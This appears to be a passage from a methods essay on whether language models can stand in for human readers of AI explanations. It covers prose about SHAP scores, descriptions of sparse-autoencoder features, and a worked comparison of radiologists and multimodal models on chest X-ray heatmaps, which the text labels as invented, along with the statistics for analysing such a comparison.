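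These percentages measure how well a sample reproduces the model's own ranking, which may differ from the human ranking. GPT-4o's correlation on the income task was 0.5, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 0.5. Collecting more answers from GPT-4o would probably just confirm that it ranks two of the conditions differently from people.

Kenny and colleagues tested whether small changes in wording affected GPT-5 mini's answers. They replaced a few words in the prompts for 50 teaching questions and ran each version eight times. The model's most common answer stayed the same in 148 of 150 combinations of question and condition.

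### Whether well-rated prose improves decisions

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen and colleagues tested decisions using language models as surrogates for human readers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both wrote and read prose about SHAP scores. Each model explained 60 weekly forecasts of a household's electricity use, using a method that LLM judges had rated highly in an earlier experiment. The readers also had the underlying data and SHAP scores on every task, so the comparison shows what the prose adds.

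| Task | Correct without prose | Correct with prose |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when three inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a forecast from normal data as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
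| Recognise a forecast from distorted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

In the task that showed five earlier weeks, only those weeks came with prose. The differences on the tasks about errors and changed inputs were not statistically significant, but the confidence intervals are wide enough to include a modest benefit. The second experiment also gave readers prose about a different week, as a placebo. They got 45.8% right with it, so prose about the correct week was hardly better than irrelevant prose.

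However, estimating a forecast's error is a weak test of an explanation. The readers chose from four ranges, and the right answer was "5% to 15%" for 29 of the 60 forecasts. Always choosing that range would score 48.3%, better than the readers did in either experiment. SHAP scores show how the model reached a forecast rather than how wrong it will be, so even reading them perfectly might not have helped.

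Accuracy with prose also differed between the two experiments, at 39.2% in one and 47.9% in the other, although the task and the type of information were the same. That difference is larger than any effect of prose on these tasks.

The result for distorted data is much stronger. Lukassen and colleagues changed the record of past electricity use so that it was too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones, then produced new forecasts, SHAP scores and prose from the false data. The readers called 70% of these forecasts reliable without the prose and 85% with it. With the prose, they also accepted slightly more of the normal forecasts, so it made them less critical in general. If half the forecasts were distorted, the prose would lower the readers' accuracy from 62.5% to 56.7%.

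The prose accurately described the SHAP scores for the distorted forecasts, so checking it against those scores would have revealed no errors. The readers needed a warning that the inputs were unusual for the season. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing such a warning separately, before the prose.

They also argue that the mere presence of text makes readers more confident. In the placebo experiment, average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without prose, 3.90 with prose about another week (the placebo) and 3.95 with prose about the right week. Only the increase for the right week was statistically significant, though the increase for the placebo came close (p = 0.051).

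It is uncertain whether people would react in the same way, especially since Bombassei De Bona and colleagues' models resembled people least on confidence. Naiseh and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o's commentaries on heatmaps provides some human evidence in the same direction. But no one has yet shown that prose makes people miss distorted data as often as it made these two models miss it.

### Same ranking, same scores or same reading

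If a language model standing in for human participants ranks explanations as people do, researchers can use it to decide which ones to test on people first. The ranking doesn't show how much an explanation helps, which someone needs to know before paying for it or relying on it in a clinic. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues therefore distinguish whether the model and people agree on which explanation does better from whether they agree on the scores.

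A study outside explainable AI shows that a language model can reproduce the direction of a human effect but get its size wrong. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) used data from 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines, some of whom also saw an AI's verdict on each headline. The verdicts raised people's ratings slightly, with an effect size of 0.003 (partial eta squared, roughly the share of variation that the verdicts explain). When the experiment was rerun with three language models, the verdicts raised their ratings too. The effect size was 0.002 for GPT-5.2 but 0.168 for Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, which is more than 50 times the human effect.

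Hoq and Weninger also cite work by Cui and colleagues, in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in dozens of psychology experiments but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. If heatmaps help radiologists more than lay readers, that difference is an interaction, so a surrogate could correctly predict that heatmaps help but fail to predict which group they help most.

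People and models can have the same average results but read an explanation differently. Chen and colleagues asked participants to think aloud as they worked with the AI. In eight income judgments with LIME, people who had been right on their own switched to the AI's wrong answer. In five of those cases, they said they had little sense of the answer and deferred to the AI. A language model could reach the same accuracy by misreading the sign of a score. With the biographies, one participant described scanning the coloured words instead of reading the text, which a model can't do if it receives only a list of words and numbers.

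To test whether people and models reasoned similarly in the loan task, Kenny and colleagues took 13 published comments by human participants and checked whether the same themes accompanied high or low ratings in the models' explanations. In 10 of the 14 models, willingness to follow a plan was reliably higher when the explanation described the plan as easy to carry out. In 11, willingness was lower when the explanation described the effort as disproportionate. This is some evidence that people and models give similar reasons, but 13 comments are a small sample of human reasoning, and a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its rating.

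Comparing answers case by case is a stronger test. Suppose a group of people and a language model each get 60% of the income cases right. If their errors were unrelated, they would still both be right or both be wrong on 52% of the cases. More overlap than that could mean they read the LIME scores alike, or only that some profiles are hard for everyone. To find out which, researchers could reverse the signs of the largest LIME scores on half of the profiles and see whether people and the model change their answers on the same ones.

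## Descriptions of highlighted text from inside a language model

It is easiest to compare people with language models case by case when both do the same task with the same display. Researchers who study the insides of language models have had such a task since 2023. The reader sees short excerpts of text, with the words that activate one small part of a model highlighted, and writes a sentence about what those words have in common. Language models now do this about as well as people on some measures. But vague descriptions can also score well, and sometimes the highlighted words have nothing in common.

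### What the highlighting shows

*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the marked words include "round" and "circular", in excerpts about a bowl, the Moon's craters and a mosquito bite. Each marked word has an activation, which measures how strongly the unit responded to it. The "round" before "bowl" has an activation of 55.5, while a "cylindrical" elsewhere has 16.75. A language model described the unit as firing on words for round or circular shapes.

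Text highlighted by a unit's activation resembles a saliency map, but an activation, unlike an attribution score, doesn't show how the unit's response affected the output. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, describe a unit that responds to tourism and, when amplified, makes the model favour place names such as Malibu and Kauai. Among 215 units for which they had good descriptions of both input and output, 70.7% promoted something other than the concept they responded to.

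The highlighted word may not be the whole cause of a unit's response, because earlier words also affect it. Liu and colleagues tested one unit on each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in the model's vocabulary by itself, and the unit stayed inactive. But it responded to words such as "flawless" when they came after "Despite". A reader who looks only at the highlighted words would miss the effect of "Despite".

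Describing highlighted text suits a comparison of people and language models because both can get the same excerpts and researchers can score their descriptions in the same way. Usually people see coloured words, while the model gets the activations as numbers. The numbers seem to give the model little advantage. When Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, 2025) left the numbers out of the prompt, median scores fell by only about 0.01. People's tendency to overrate long coloured words may matter more than this difference in format.

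Early studies highlighted the activations of single neurons, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers now usually train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of learned features. From the internal state *x*, it computes the feature activations *f*, and from these it rebuilds an approximation of *x*:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

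ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once, so typically fewer than 1% are active for a given input. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is one feature's direction. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines an autoencoder that turns 3,584 numbers into 16,384 features. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, but training does not guarantee this.

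### Scoring a description by prediction

Nobody knows the correct description of a learned feature, so researchers test whether a description helps someone else predict the feature's activations. One reader writes the description from a set of highlighted excerpts. A second reader, usually a language model, gets the description and new excerpts without highlighting, and predicts the activations. The researchers then compare the predicted activations with the real ones. This is the same idea as simulatability, except that the reader predicts one feature's activations instead of the task model's output.

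In the original version, called simulation scoring, the second reader predicts the feature's activation on every word, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Suppose two readers have described a feature for round shapes differently, and the text contains the words "near the round bowl".

| | near | the | round | bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
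| Prediction from "round shapes" | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Prediction from "kitchenware" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The correlation is 0.98 for "round shapes" and −0.14 for "kitchenware". (A real test would use many excerpts.)

Detection scoring tests only whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt. Both descriptions would lead to the right answer here, although one points to the wrong word. Catching the wrong description requires other excerpts, such as one about saucepans with nothing round in it. A third method, fuzzing, marks some words and tests whether the marks are in the right place.

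Detection became popular largely because it costs less than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B costs $588 by detection and $3,600 by the cheaper form of simulation. Detection also tests whether a description wrongly covers texts where the feature is inactive, a check that simulation scoring traditionally left out.

### Who writes better descriptions

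In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write and score descriptions of neurons in GPT-2, an older model, and had contractors write descriptions for comparison. According to OpenAI's summary, published under the same title, GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons, and just over 1,000 of the descriptions scored 0.8 or more. The vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's. If GPT-4 favoured its own wording when scoring, the true gap was larger.

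In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues then checked whether each neuron fired on all the texts that fitted GPT-4's description of it and on no others. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates.

Two years later, Paulo and colleagues found a much smaller gap on features from sparse autoencoders. The table shows median scores. Guessing would score about 0.5 on fuzzing and detection and about 0 on simulation.

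| Who wrote the description | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Random description | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

In Paulo and colleagues' study, descriptions by people and by the two larger models scored similarly on fuzzing and detection, but people did better on simulation, the strictest test of which words matter and how much. The paper calls the descriptions similar, which is accurate only for the first two tests. The human descriptions covered only 100 features, and the models tested are now far behind the best ones, so the result is weak evidence about whether people or models would write better descriptions today.

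Jin and colleagues had three annotators write descriptions of 30 features from the same excerpts that a language model had seen, then predict whether each feature would be active in 15 new texts. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time on average, with each annotator disagreeing with it on 10 to 15 of 450 predictions.

Many of these predictions must have been easy. In the published example, the new texts for the round-shapes feature include one about Facebook and one about Syria, which any reader would rule out. Only a text about the "eleventh round" of a racing series takes some thought. The annotators' scores for individual features correlated less closely with the model's, at 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86. The study measured agreement rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show whether people or GPT-5-mini read the excerpts better.

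### When people only approve the description

Most human checks are less demanding than this. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted texts that the features responded to, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (describes the activation). The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, so the automatic scores follow human judgement to some extent. But a description could get the top rating even if it also fitted texts where the feature is inactive.

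In September 2026, Liu and colleagues validated their own system on 40 features. The system describes what activates a feature, what the feature promotes and how the two are connected. A language model scores the connection from 1 to 5, and 4 is a pass. Two researchers experienced with sparse autoencoders rated the same connections without seeing the scores. One agreed with the system's pass or fail on 38 features and the other on 37.

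Chance can't explain agreement this high. The two researchers agreed with each other on 92.5% of the features, with a kappa of 0.826, which implies that chance would have produced agreement on about 57%. So the system's score is a reasonable substitute for these two people's approval. But they judged finished descriptions and didn't have to work out from the excerpts what a feature responds to. A person can find a description plausible without being able to write it or having looked for a better one.

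Seeing a description first can also change what people find in the text. One of the three experts who tested DECODE read the suggested description "missing" before the excerpts, looked for that idea, found few matches and decided the description needed revision. Later the same expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. This expert reversed two more judgements in the same way, while the two who read the excerpts first showed no such effect. Three reversals by one person are weak evidence, but the problem is easy to avoid if people write their own description before they see the model's. A second reader should then test both on the same new texts.

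### Descriptions that fit too many features

A description can be true of a feature without distinguishing it from other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed labels that experts had written for 722 features of two small language models. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 features, although the experts' notes show that some of these responded to plural nouns in algebra and others to those in several languages.

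The collection contains many features from the same area of grammar, so a random sample would probably have fewer shared labels. Even so, people have this problem as much as models do. Expert readers wrote labels that averaged three words, despite having plenty of information.

Such labels lose little under detection scoring. If the inactive texts are random, "plural nouns" may separate them well from the active ones for all 101 features. McCann proposes a harder test, which uses texts where one feature is active and a similar one is not, and vice versa. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5, the same as guessing. McCann didn't run this test, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar one that uses, for each feature, up to 50 inactive texts in which a similar feature fires. Two language models from different developers also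 test each other's descriptions, so neither scores its own.

Similar features may be hard for any reader to tell apart. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on an open model and had difficulty distinguishing features with related themes.

### Excerpts that mislead the reader

Researchers often show only the excerpts with the strongest activations, which can hide part of what a feature responds to. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a feature's strongest excerpts concerned buffers, such as those in chemistry or computing. From these, a language model wrote a description about things that separate or protect, which scored 0.74 on detection. Given excerpts from the full range of activations, the model added "buff" and the television character Buffy to its description, and the score rose to 0.93.

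Weaker activations can also obscure a pattern. For another feature, the excerpts that activated it most strongly were clearly about food, often leftovers, and the description based on them scored 0.89. When the model was given excerpts from the full range of activations, it wrote a vague description about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

A person who saw only the excerpts about buffers couldn't have guessed Buffy either. Close agreement between people and a language model therefore doesn't show that their descriptions are right, since both may have drawn the same wrong conclusion from the same unrepresentative excerpts. The mistake will affect their scores only if the test texts also include weak activations.

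In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a language model to describe a feature from its direction alone, without excerpts. People can't read a direction, which is a list of thousands of numbers, in this way, so they and the model no longer read the same display.

### Bad readings and unreadable features

A low score can mean that the reader missed a pattern or that there was no pattern to find. DECODE (November 2026) is a visual tool for telling these two cases apart. Its users look at excerpts from the full range of activations, along with descriptions by three language models and the descriptions' scores, then put each feature in one of five categories.

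| Category | What the user finds | Source of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The descriptions fit the excerpts | None |
| Missed syntax | The descriptions leave out a shared spelling or word form | The reader |
| Missed context | The descriptions leave out a shared topic or tone | The reader |
| Noisy activation | The excerpts have no coherent pattern | The feature |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary point | The features |

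One expert found a feature that responded to words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Descriptions of each feature looked accurate, and only comparing the two revealed this odd exception.

Each expert spent about two hours with the tool and assigned final categories to 85 to 106 features by hand. A classifier then extended these judgements to all 16,384 features. It classed 45% to 51% as well explained and 43% to 46% as noisy. The language models had missed a pattern in only 5% to 9%, so for this autoencoder, a better reader of the highlighted text would fix few of the failures.

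The exact percentages are unreliable. Kim and colleagues compared the experts' categories with a reference set that one of the researchers had labelled after consulting Claude Opus 4.8's answers. The labels given by hand had an average F1 score of 0.60 to 0.65 across the five categories, where 1 is perfect, while the classifier's labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29. But noisy features also outnumbered missed patterns in every expert's own labels, by 16 to 5, 20 to 9 and 25 to 6, so the classifier didn't create the difference.

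Automatic scores alone did badly at finding the noisy features. A rule based on DECODE's default cut-offs caught 10% of them and classified 58% as well explained. But the rule was very lenient, because it accepted descriptions with an average score of 0.35 even though guessing scores 0.5. A stricter rule might have caught more.

A comparison of people and language models should include some features without a pattern and let both readers say that they see none. Otherwise, it can't distinguish a reader who invents a description from one who would have recognised the noise. Researchers can make items with a known answer by mixing excerpts from unrelated features, a form of shuffled explanation. For real features, if only one reader's description predicts new activations well, the other reader missed something. If both descriptions fail, the feature may be unreadable, or both readers may have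 missed the same pattern. One of the DECODE experts found patterns of spelling and word form easier to overlook than patterns of meaning, so researchers should check for them again before concluding that a feature is unreadable.

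## A worked comparison, from design to verdict

Suppose a hospital wants to check its X-ray classifiers for shortcuts and must choose who will read the heatmaps, its radiologists or a multimodal language model. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* describes real cases in which saliency maps highlighted tubes, heart-monitor wires and annotations as well as the lungs. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) describes a method that uses a vision-language model to detect such shortcuts. The hospital's study and all its scores, sample sizes and intervals are invented, but a real study could follow the same steps.

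### The X-rays, the question and the readers

The researchers train two classifiers to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays. They plant a shortcut for one classifier by adding a small letter K to the top right corner of most training X-rays that show pneumonia. In the other classifier's training data, the K is equally common with and without pneumonia, so it doesn't help predict the disease.

They then add a K to 300 new X-rays and run a classifier on each with and without the letter. If the label changes, the classifier relied on the K. They choose 150 X-rays where the label changes and 150 where it doesn't, with the same number of wrong diagnoses in each group. Otherwise, a radiologist could guess whether the classifier relied on the K by noticing a "pneumonia" label on healthy lungs.

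Each screen shows an X-ray, the classifier's label and its probability for that label. Readers answer the question "Would the label change if someone removed the letter K from the top right corner?" Because the question names the K, it tests whether readers can confirm a suspicion, not whether they would form one on their own.

Readers see the X-ray with no heatmap, with its real Grad-CAM heatmap or with a shuffled heatmap from another X-ray. If the researchers swapped heatmaps only between X-rays from the same classifier, the shuffled ones would still show a red corner whenever that classifier relied on the K, making them almost as informative as the real ones. They therefore take half of the shuffled heatmaps from X-rays where the K matters and half from X-rays where it doesn't, regardless of the right answer for the X-ray underneath.

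Twelve radiologists and six multimodal models from different developers read the same images. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, recommend at least four readers for results that should apply to other readers and cases. In their example, which compares two kinds of MRI scan, a study needs 170 cases with six radiologists and 213 with five. With three radiologists, 2,000 cases would not be enough.

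Each radiologist sees every X-ray once, so memory of an earlier reading can't affect the answer. The X-rays appear in random order, with 100 in each condition. Each condition uses a different set for each of the three groups of four radiologists, so every X-ray appears in every condition. When radiologists read the same case twice, researchers often wait at least a month between readings, according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*. The language models can see every X-ray in all three conditions, because each question goes into a separate session with no memory of the others.

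### Piloting the question

A pilot can reveal that readers misunderstand the question. For example, an early draft might call the K "the marker", a word radiologists already use for the letters L and R that label the left and right sides of the body.

Simulated participants may catch such problems before anyone recruits a radiologist. In *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) have a language model answer a draft study as 50 different people, then search its reasoning for signs that a question is unclear. They tested the system on a survey about AI-generated misinformation and rated each criticism of the survey from 0 to 3. The simulation's criticisms averaged 2.44, while those from a pilot with six online participants averaged 1.53.

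A language model that read the draft without simulating anyone averaged 2.31, which was not significantly lower. The simulation found 49 serious problems that this simpler method missed, and missed 11 that the simpler method found. But the simulation used Claude Opus 4.8 to write its criticisms and the simpler method used Opus 4.6, so the newer model may explain part of the difference. The ratings also came from the simulation system's own developers.

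The hospital's researchers could use a simulation to improve the wording and then ask three radiologists outside the main study to think aloud over 30 X-rays. They should not use simulated answers to predict the result or choose the sample size. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that language models' answers vary less than people's, so a sample-size calculation based on simulated answers can make a far too small study look adequate.

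### Who wins depends on the comparison

Before collecting any data, the researchers preregister one main outcome, which is radiologists' gain in accuracy from the real heatmap over the shuffled one, minus the language models' gain. All other outcomes are exploratory. Preregistration matters especially with language models, because trying another prompt or setting takes almost no effort. The table shows the invented results.

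| Readers | No heatmap | Shuffled heatmap | Real heatmap | Real minus shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 55% | 54% | 70% | 16 points |
| Language models | 72% | 75% | 76% | 1 point |

With real heatmaps, the language models' accuracy is 6 points higher than the radiologists'. But the models do almost as well with a heatmap from the wrong X-ray, so their lead doesn't come from reading heatmaps. The radiologists perform close to chance unless they see the real heatmap.

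The preregistered outcome is a difference of differences. If *A* is accuracy, *E* stands for the experts and *M* for the language models, it is

$$D = \bigl(A^{E}_{\text{real}} - A^{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\bigr) - \bigl(A^{M}_{\text{real}} - A^{M}_{\text{shuffled}}\bigr) = (70 - 54) - (76 - 75) = 15 \text{ points}$$

Any advantage that adds the same number of points with both kinds of heatmap cancels out. A ceiling effect would not cancel out, but the language models had room to gain 25 points and gained 1. The radiologists gained 16 points out of a possible 46.

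The language models may have scored 72% without a heatmap by using the classifier's probability. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* assumes that classifiers tend to be more certain when they rely on a shortcut, because shortcuts are easier to learn than real signs of disease. A language model that has picked up this assumption from machine-learning papers could answer yes whenever the probability is high, while most radiologists would have no reason to. The researchers can test this by repeating the no-heatmap condition with the probabilities hidden.

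### Putting an interval on the difference

The simplest interval uses a single gain for each radiologist, calculated as their accuracy with real heatmaps minus their accuracy with shuffled ones. Suppose the 12 gains average 16 points, with a standard deviation of 10.4. The standard error is then 10.4/√12, or 3.0 points. With 12 people, a 95% interval extends 2.2 standard errors, or 6.6 points, on either side of the average.

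Suppose the six language models gained −3, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 5 points, an average of 1. If the researchers limit their claim to these six models, they can subtract that average as a fixed number. The difference of differences is then 15 points, with an interval from about 8 to 22.

This interval describes what might happen if other radiologists read the same X-rays. To allow for different X-rays as well, the researchers can use a bootstrap. They randomly draw 12 radiologists and 300 X-rays from the study, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each X-ray drawn keeps all its answers, including those from the language models. The researchers recalculate the difference, repeat the process 10,000 times and take the range of the middle 95% of results. In the invented study, that range runs from 7 to 23 points.

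Testing each group separately and comparing the verdicts would be a mistake. Suppose instead that the radiologists had gained 6 points, with an interval from 1 to 11, and the language models 4 points, with an interval from −1 to 9. Only the radiologists' gain would be statistically significant, but the two gains would differ by 2 points, with an interval from about −5 to 9. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this error very common and recommend comparing the two effects directly in a single test.

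### Why 300 answers are not 300 readers

Asking one language model every question 300 times would be cheaper, but the researchers would have only one reader, even if they claimed 300. The extra answers would give a more precise estimate of that model's accuracy on these X-rays, but no information about how other models would do. Similarly, asking one radiologist the same question 300 times wouldn't show how other radiologists read heatmaps.

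Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. Makin and Orban de Xivry give the example of a study that measures ten people twice and looks for a correlation. With ten independent data points, a correlation must reach 0.63 to be statistically significant. If the researchers wrongly treat all 20 measurements as independent, 0.44 is enough.

Even when a study is only about one language model, repeated answers to the same question add less information than answers to new ones. *GYROval* (2026) uses a standard formula for this, the design effect:

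$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho\,(n - 1)$$

Here *n* is the number of answers per question and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same question. Suppose a language model answers three wordings of the question for each of the 300 X-rays, and *ρ* is 0.8. The design effect is 2.6, so the 900 answers carry about as much information as 346 independent ones. Ignoring this makes results look more certain than they are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

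A mixed-effects model, a form of regression for grouped data, can analyse all the answers together without treating them as independent. For reader *r* and X-ray *c*, the comparison of real and shuffled heatmaps could use

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{correct}_{rc}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 M_r + \beta_2 H_{rc} + \beta_3 M_r H_{rc} + u_r + w_r H_{rc} + v_c$$

*M* is 1 for a language model and 0 for a radiologist, and *H* is 1 for a real heatmap and 0 for a shuffled one. The logit is the log-odds of a correct answer. The coefficient *β*<sub>3</sub> is the difference of differences on the log-odds scale, which is how much the benefit of the real heatmap differs between the two groups. The researchers can convert the result to percentage points.

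The last three terms describe individual readers and cases. Some readers are better in general (*u*), some gain more from the real heatmap (*w*), and some X-rays are easier (*v*). The regression treats these as random effects, meaning it estimates how much readers and X-rays vary and allows for that variation when calculating the uncertainty.

Leaving out *w* can make a result look more precise than it is. When Truss and colleagues allowed the effect of AI-written text on perceived understanding to vary between people, the estimated gain stayed at 0.35 points, but its standard error rose from 0.041 to 0.066.

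The hospital's researchers give each of the six language models its own fixed coefficients and use random effects only for radiologists and X-rays, so their conclusions apply only to these six models. The simplest alternative would be to count each model as a single reader, as *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does. That would treat the six as a random sample of all language models, and six are too few to estimate how much such models vary. Lin suggests at least 20 for stable estimates and, with fewer than five, recommends simply describing the results for the models tested.

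### Agreement is not correctness

The researchers may also want to know whether radiologists and language models give the same answers. The table uses invented data to compare one radiologist with one language model on the 100 X-rays that the radiologist saw with real heatmaps.

| | Language model: yes | Language model: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist: yes | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Radiologist: no | 15 | 25 | 40 |
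| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 70 of the 100 cases, but some of that agreement is due to chance. Each answers yes 60% of the time, so if their answers were unrelated, both would answer yes on 36% of cases and no on 16%. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with this 52%:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.375$$

The two readers therefore achieved 37.5% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

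Kappa doesn't show who is right, because its formula doesn't include the correct answers. When the two readers disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. Their average accuracy could therefore range from 15%, if they are wrong on all 70 cases where they agree, to 85%, if they are right on all 70, and kappa would still be 0.375. If the radiologist scored 70% on these X-rays and the language model 76%, they were both right on 58 cases and both wrong on 12.

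High agreement overall can also hide a consistent error. In *DifFRACT* (2026), a vision-language model labelled generated images. In four of five experiments, it agreed with human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. In the fifth, the annotators no longer recognised 114 stick-like objects as bats, but the model labelled 53 of them as clear baseball bats.

Discussion can also raise kappa. In the simulated-pilot study, the researchers who rated the criticisms discussed their disagreements and revised their written rules between rounds. Their kappa for one type of criticism rose from 0.48 to 0.77 in a single round. They had learned to apply the rules in the same way, but the rules could still be wrong.

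### Controls and the signs that one is missing

Each control in the invented study excludes another explanation for the result. The last column shows what to look for in a published study.

| Control | Rival explanation it excludes | Sign that it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| No-heatmap condition | Readers can answer from the X-ray, label and probability alone | The paper reports accuracy only with heatmaps |
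| Shuffled heatmap | Any coloured overlay changes how readers answer | The only comparison is between a heatmap and none |
| Label shown in every condition | The heatmap helps by revealing the label | Only readers with the explanation can tell what the classifier predicted |
| Answer key from rerunning the classifier | Readers share the same mistaken belief | "Correct" means that an expert or another language model agreed |
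| Equal numbers of yes and no cases | Readers score well by always suspecting a shortcut | Every classifier in the test has a shortcut |
| Same images and instructions for both groups | One group had an easier format or a hint | People saw pictures while the language model got numbers |
| X-rays rotated between conditions | Readers remember cases or improve with practice | Everyone worked without heatmaps first |
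| Several language models | The result reflects one model's quirks | The sample size counts answers instead of readers |
| Several wordings, chosen in advance | The prompt happened to suit the language model | The paper gives one prompt and doesn't explain how the researchers chose it |
| Preregistered main outcome | The researchers chose the most favourable comparison afterwards | The abstract highlights a comparison that the plan didn't mention |

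Gaps in the language-model controls are easier to repair than gaps in the human ones. Researchers can rerun a model with a shuffled heatmap in an afternoon, but radiologists who have already seen the X-rays can't read them again as if for the first time. Researchers should therefore settle the human controls first.

### Prompts, versions and the written record

The researchers fix three wordings of the question before the study. Each radiologist gets each wording on a third of the X-rays, and each language model gets all three on every X-ray. The results should appear separately for each wording, because averages can hide large differences between them. For example, the language models' average gain of 1 point could come from a gain of 13 points with one wording and a loss of 5 with each of the others. In that case, a researcher who kept only the wording with the 13-point gain would report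 a difference of 3 points between radiologists and language models instead of 15.

Small changes in format can also affect a model's answers. Lin cites a study in which replacing labels such as "Case 1" with "(A)" dramatically changed language models' moral judgments. Answers can still vary between runs even when the temperature, which controls randomness, is set to zero.

Developers can update a language model without changing its product name. Lin cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found substantial differences in performance between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The hospital's researchers should therefore record the exact version and the date of every answer, keep the full replies, and collect all the answers within a few days if they can. If the hospital later switches to a new version, it should repeat the test on X-rays that the developer is unlikely to have used in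 training.

*GUIDE-LLM* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) is a checklist for reporting such details in behavioural and social science. According to LMU Munich's *We introduce GUIDE-LLM* (2026), more than 80 experts designed it. It has 14 core items and 8 optional ones. For the invented study, the most important entries would be:

| Item | What the researchers would report |
|---|---|
| Model name and access | Exact version of each language model, dates, and a separate session for every question |
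| Settings | Temperature, reasoning level and number of answers per question |
| Memory | Switched off |
| Prompts | All three wordings in full, any system instructions, and changes made after the pilot |
| Human validation | Who checked the replies, how many they checked, and their agreement (such as Cohen's kappa) |
| Post-processing | How the researchers scored replies that were neither yes nor no |
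| Training data leakage (optional) | Whether the X-rays came from a public collection |

*How to use GUIDE-LLM* recommends filling in the checklist during the study and completing the relevant parts separately for each language model. Truss and colleagues' completed checklist is useful because it records that the text for their main study came through a programming interface in August 2026, while the text for an earlier version came from the ChatGPT website. They also state that they couldn't rule out hidden instructions from the provider.

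Researchers could complete the checklist and still make an unfair comparison, because the checklist has no item on the unit of analysis. For example, they could count 300 answers from one language model as 300 readers. The hospital's researchers should therefore also report the numbers of radiologists, language models, X-rays and answers separately.

### The hospital's decision

The hospital should choose the radiologists if it wants someone to interpret heatmaps. If it only wants to know whether these two classifiers rely on the K, the language models are the better choice on these figures, and they hardly need the heatmaps. But their 6-point lead over the radiologists was not the preregistered outcome, so it needs its own interval and preferably a second study.

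The choice also depends on whether future classifiers will resemble these two. If the language models relied on high probabilities, their advantage could disappear with a classifier that is very confident about every X-ray. The radiologists could still look for a red patch over the K, as long as the heatmap was faithful. Before relying on either group for other classifiers, the hospital should repeat the study with different networks and a less obvious shortcut than a letter in the corner.
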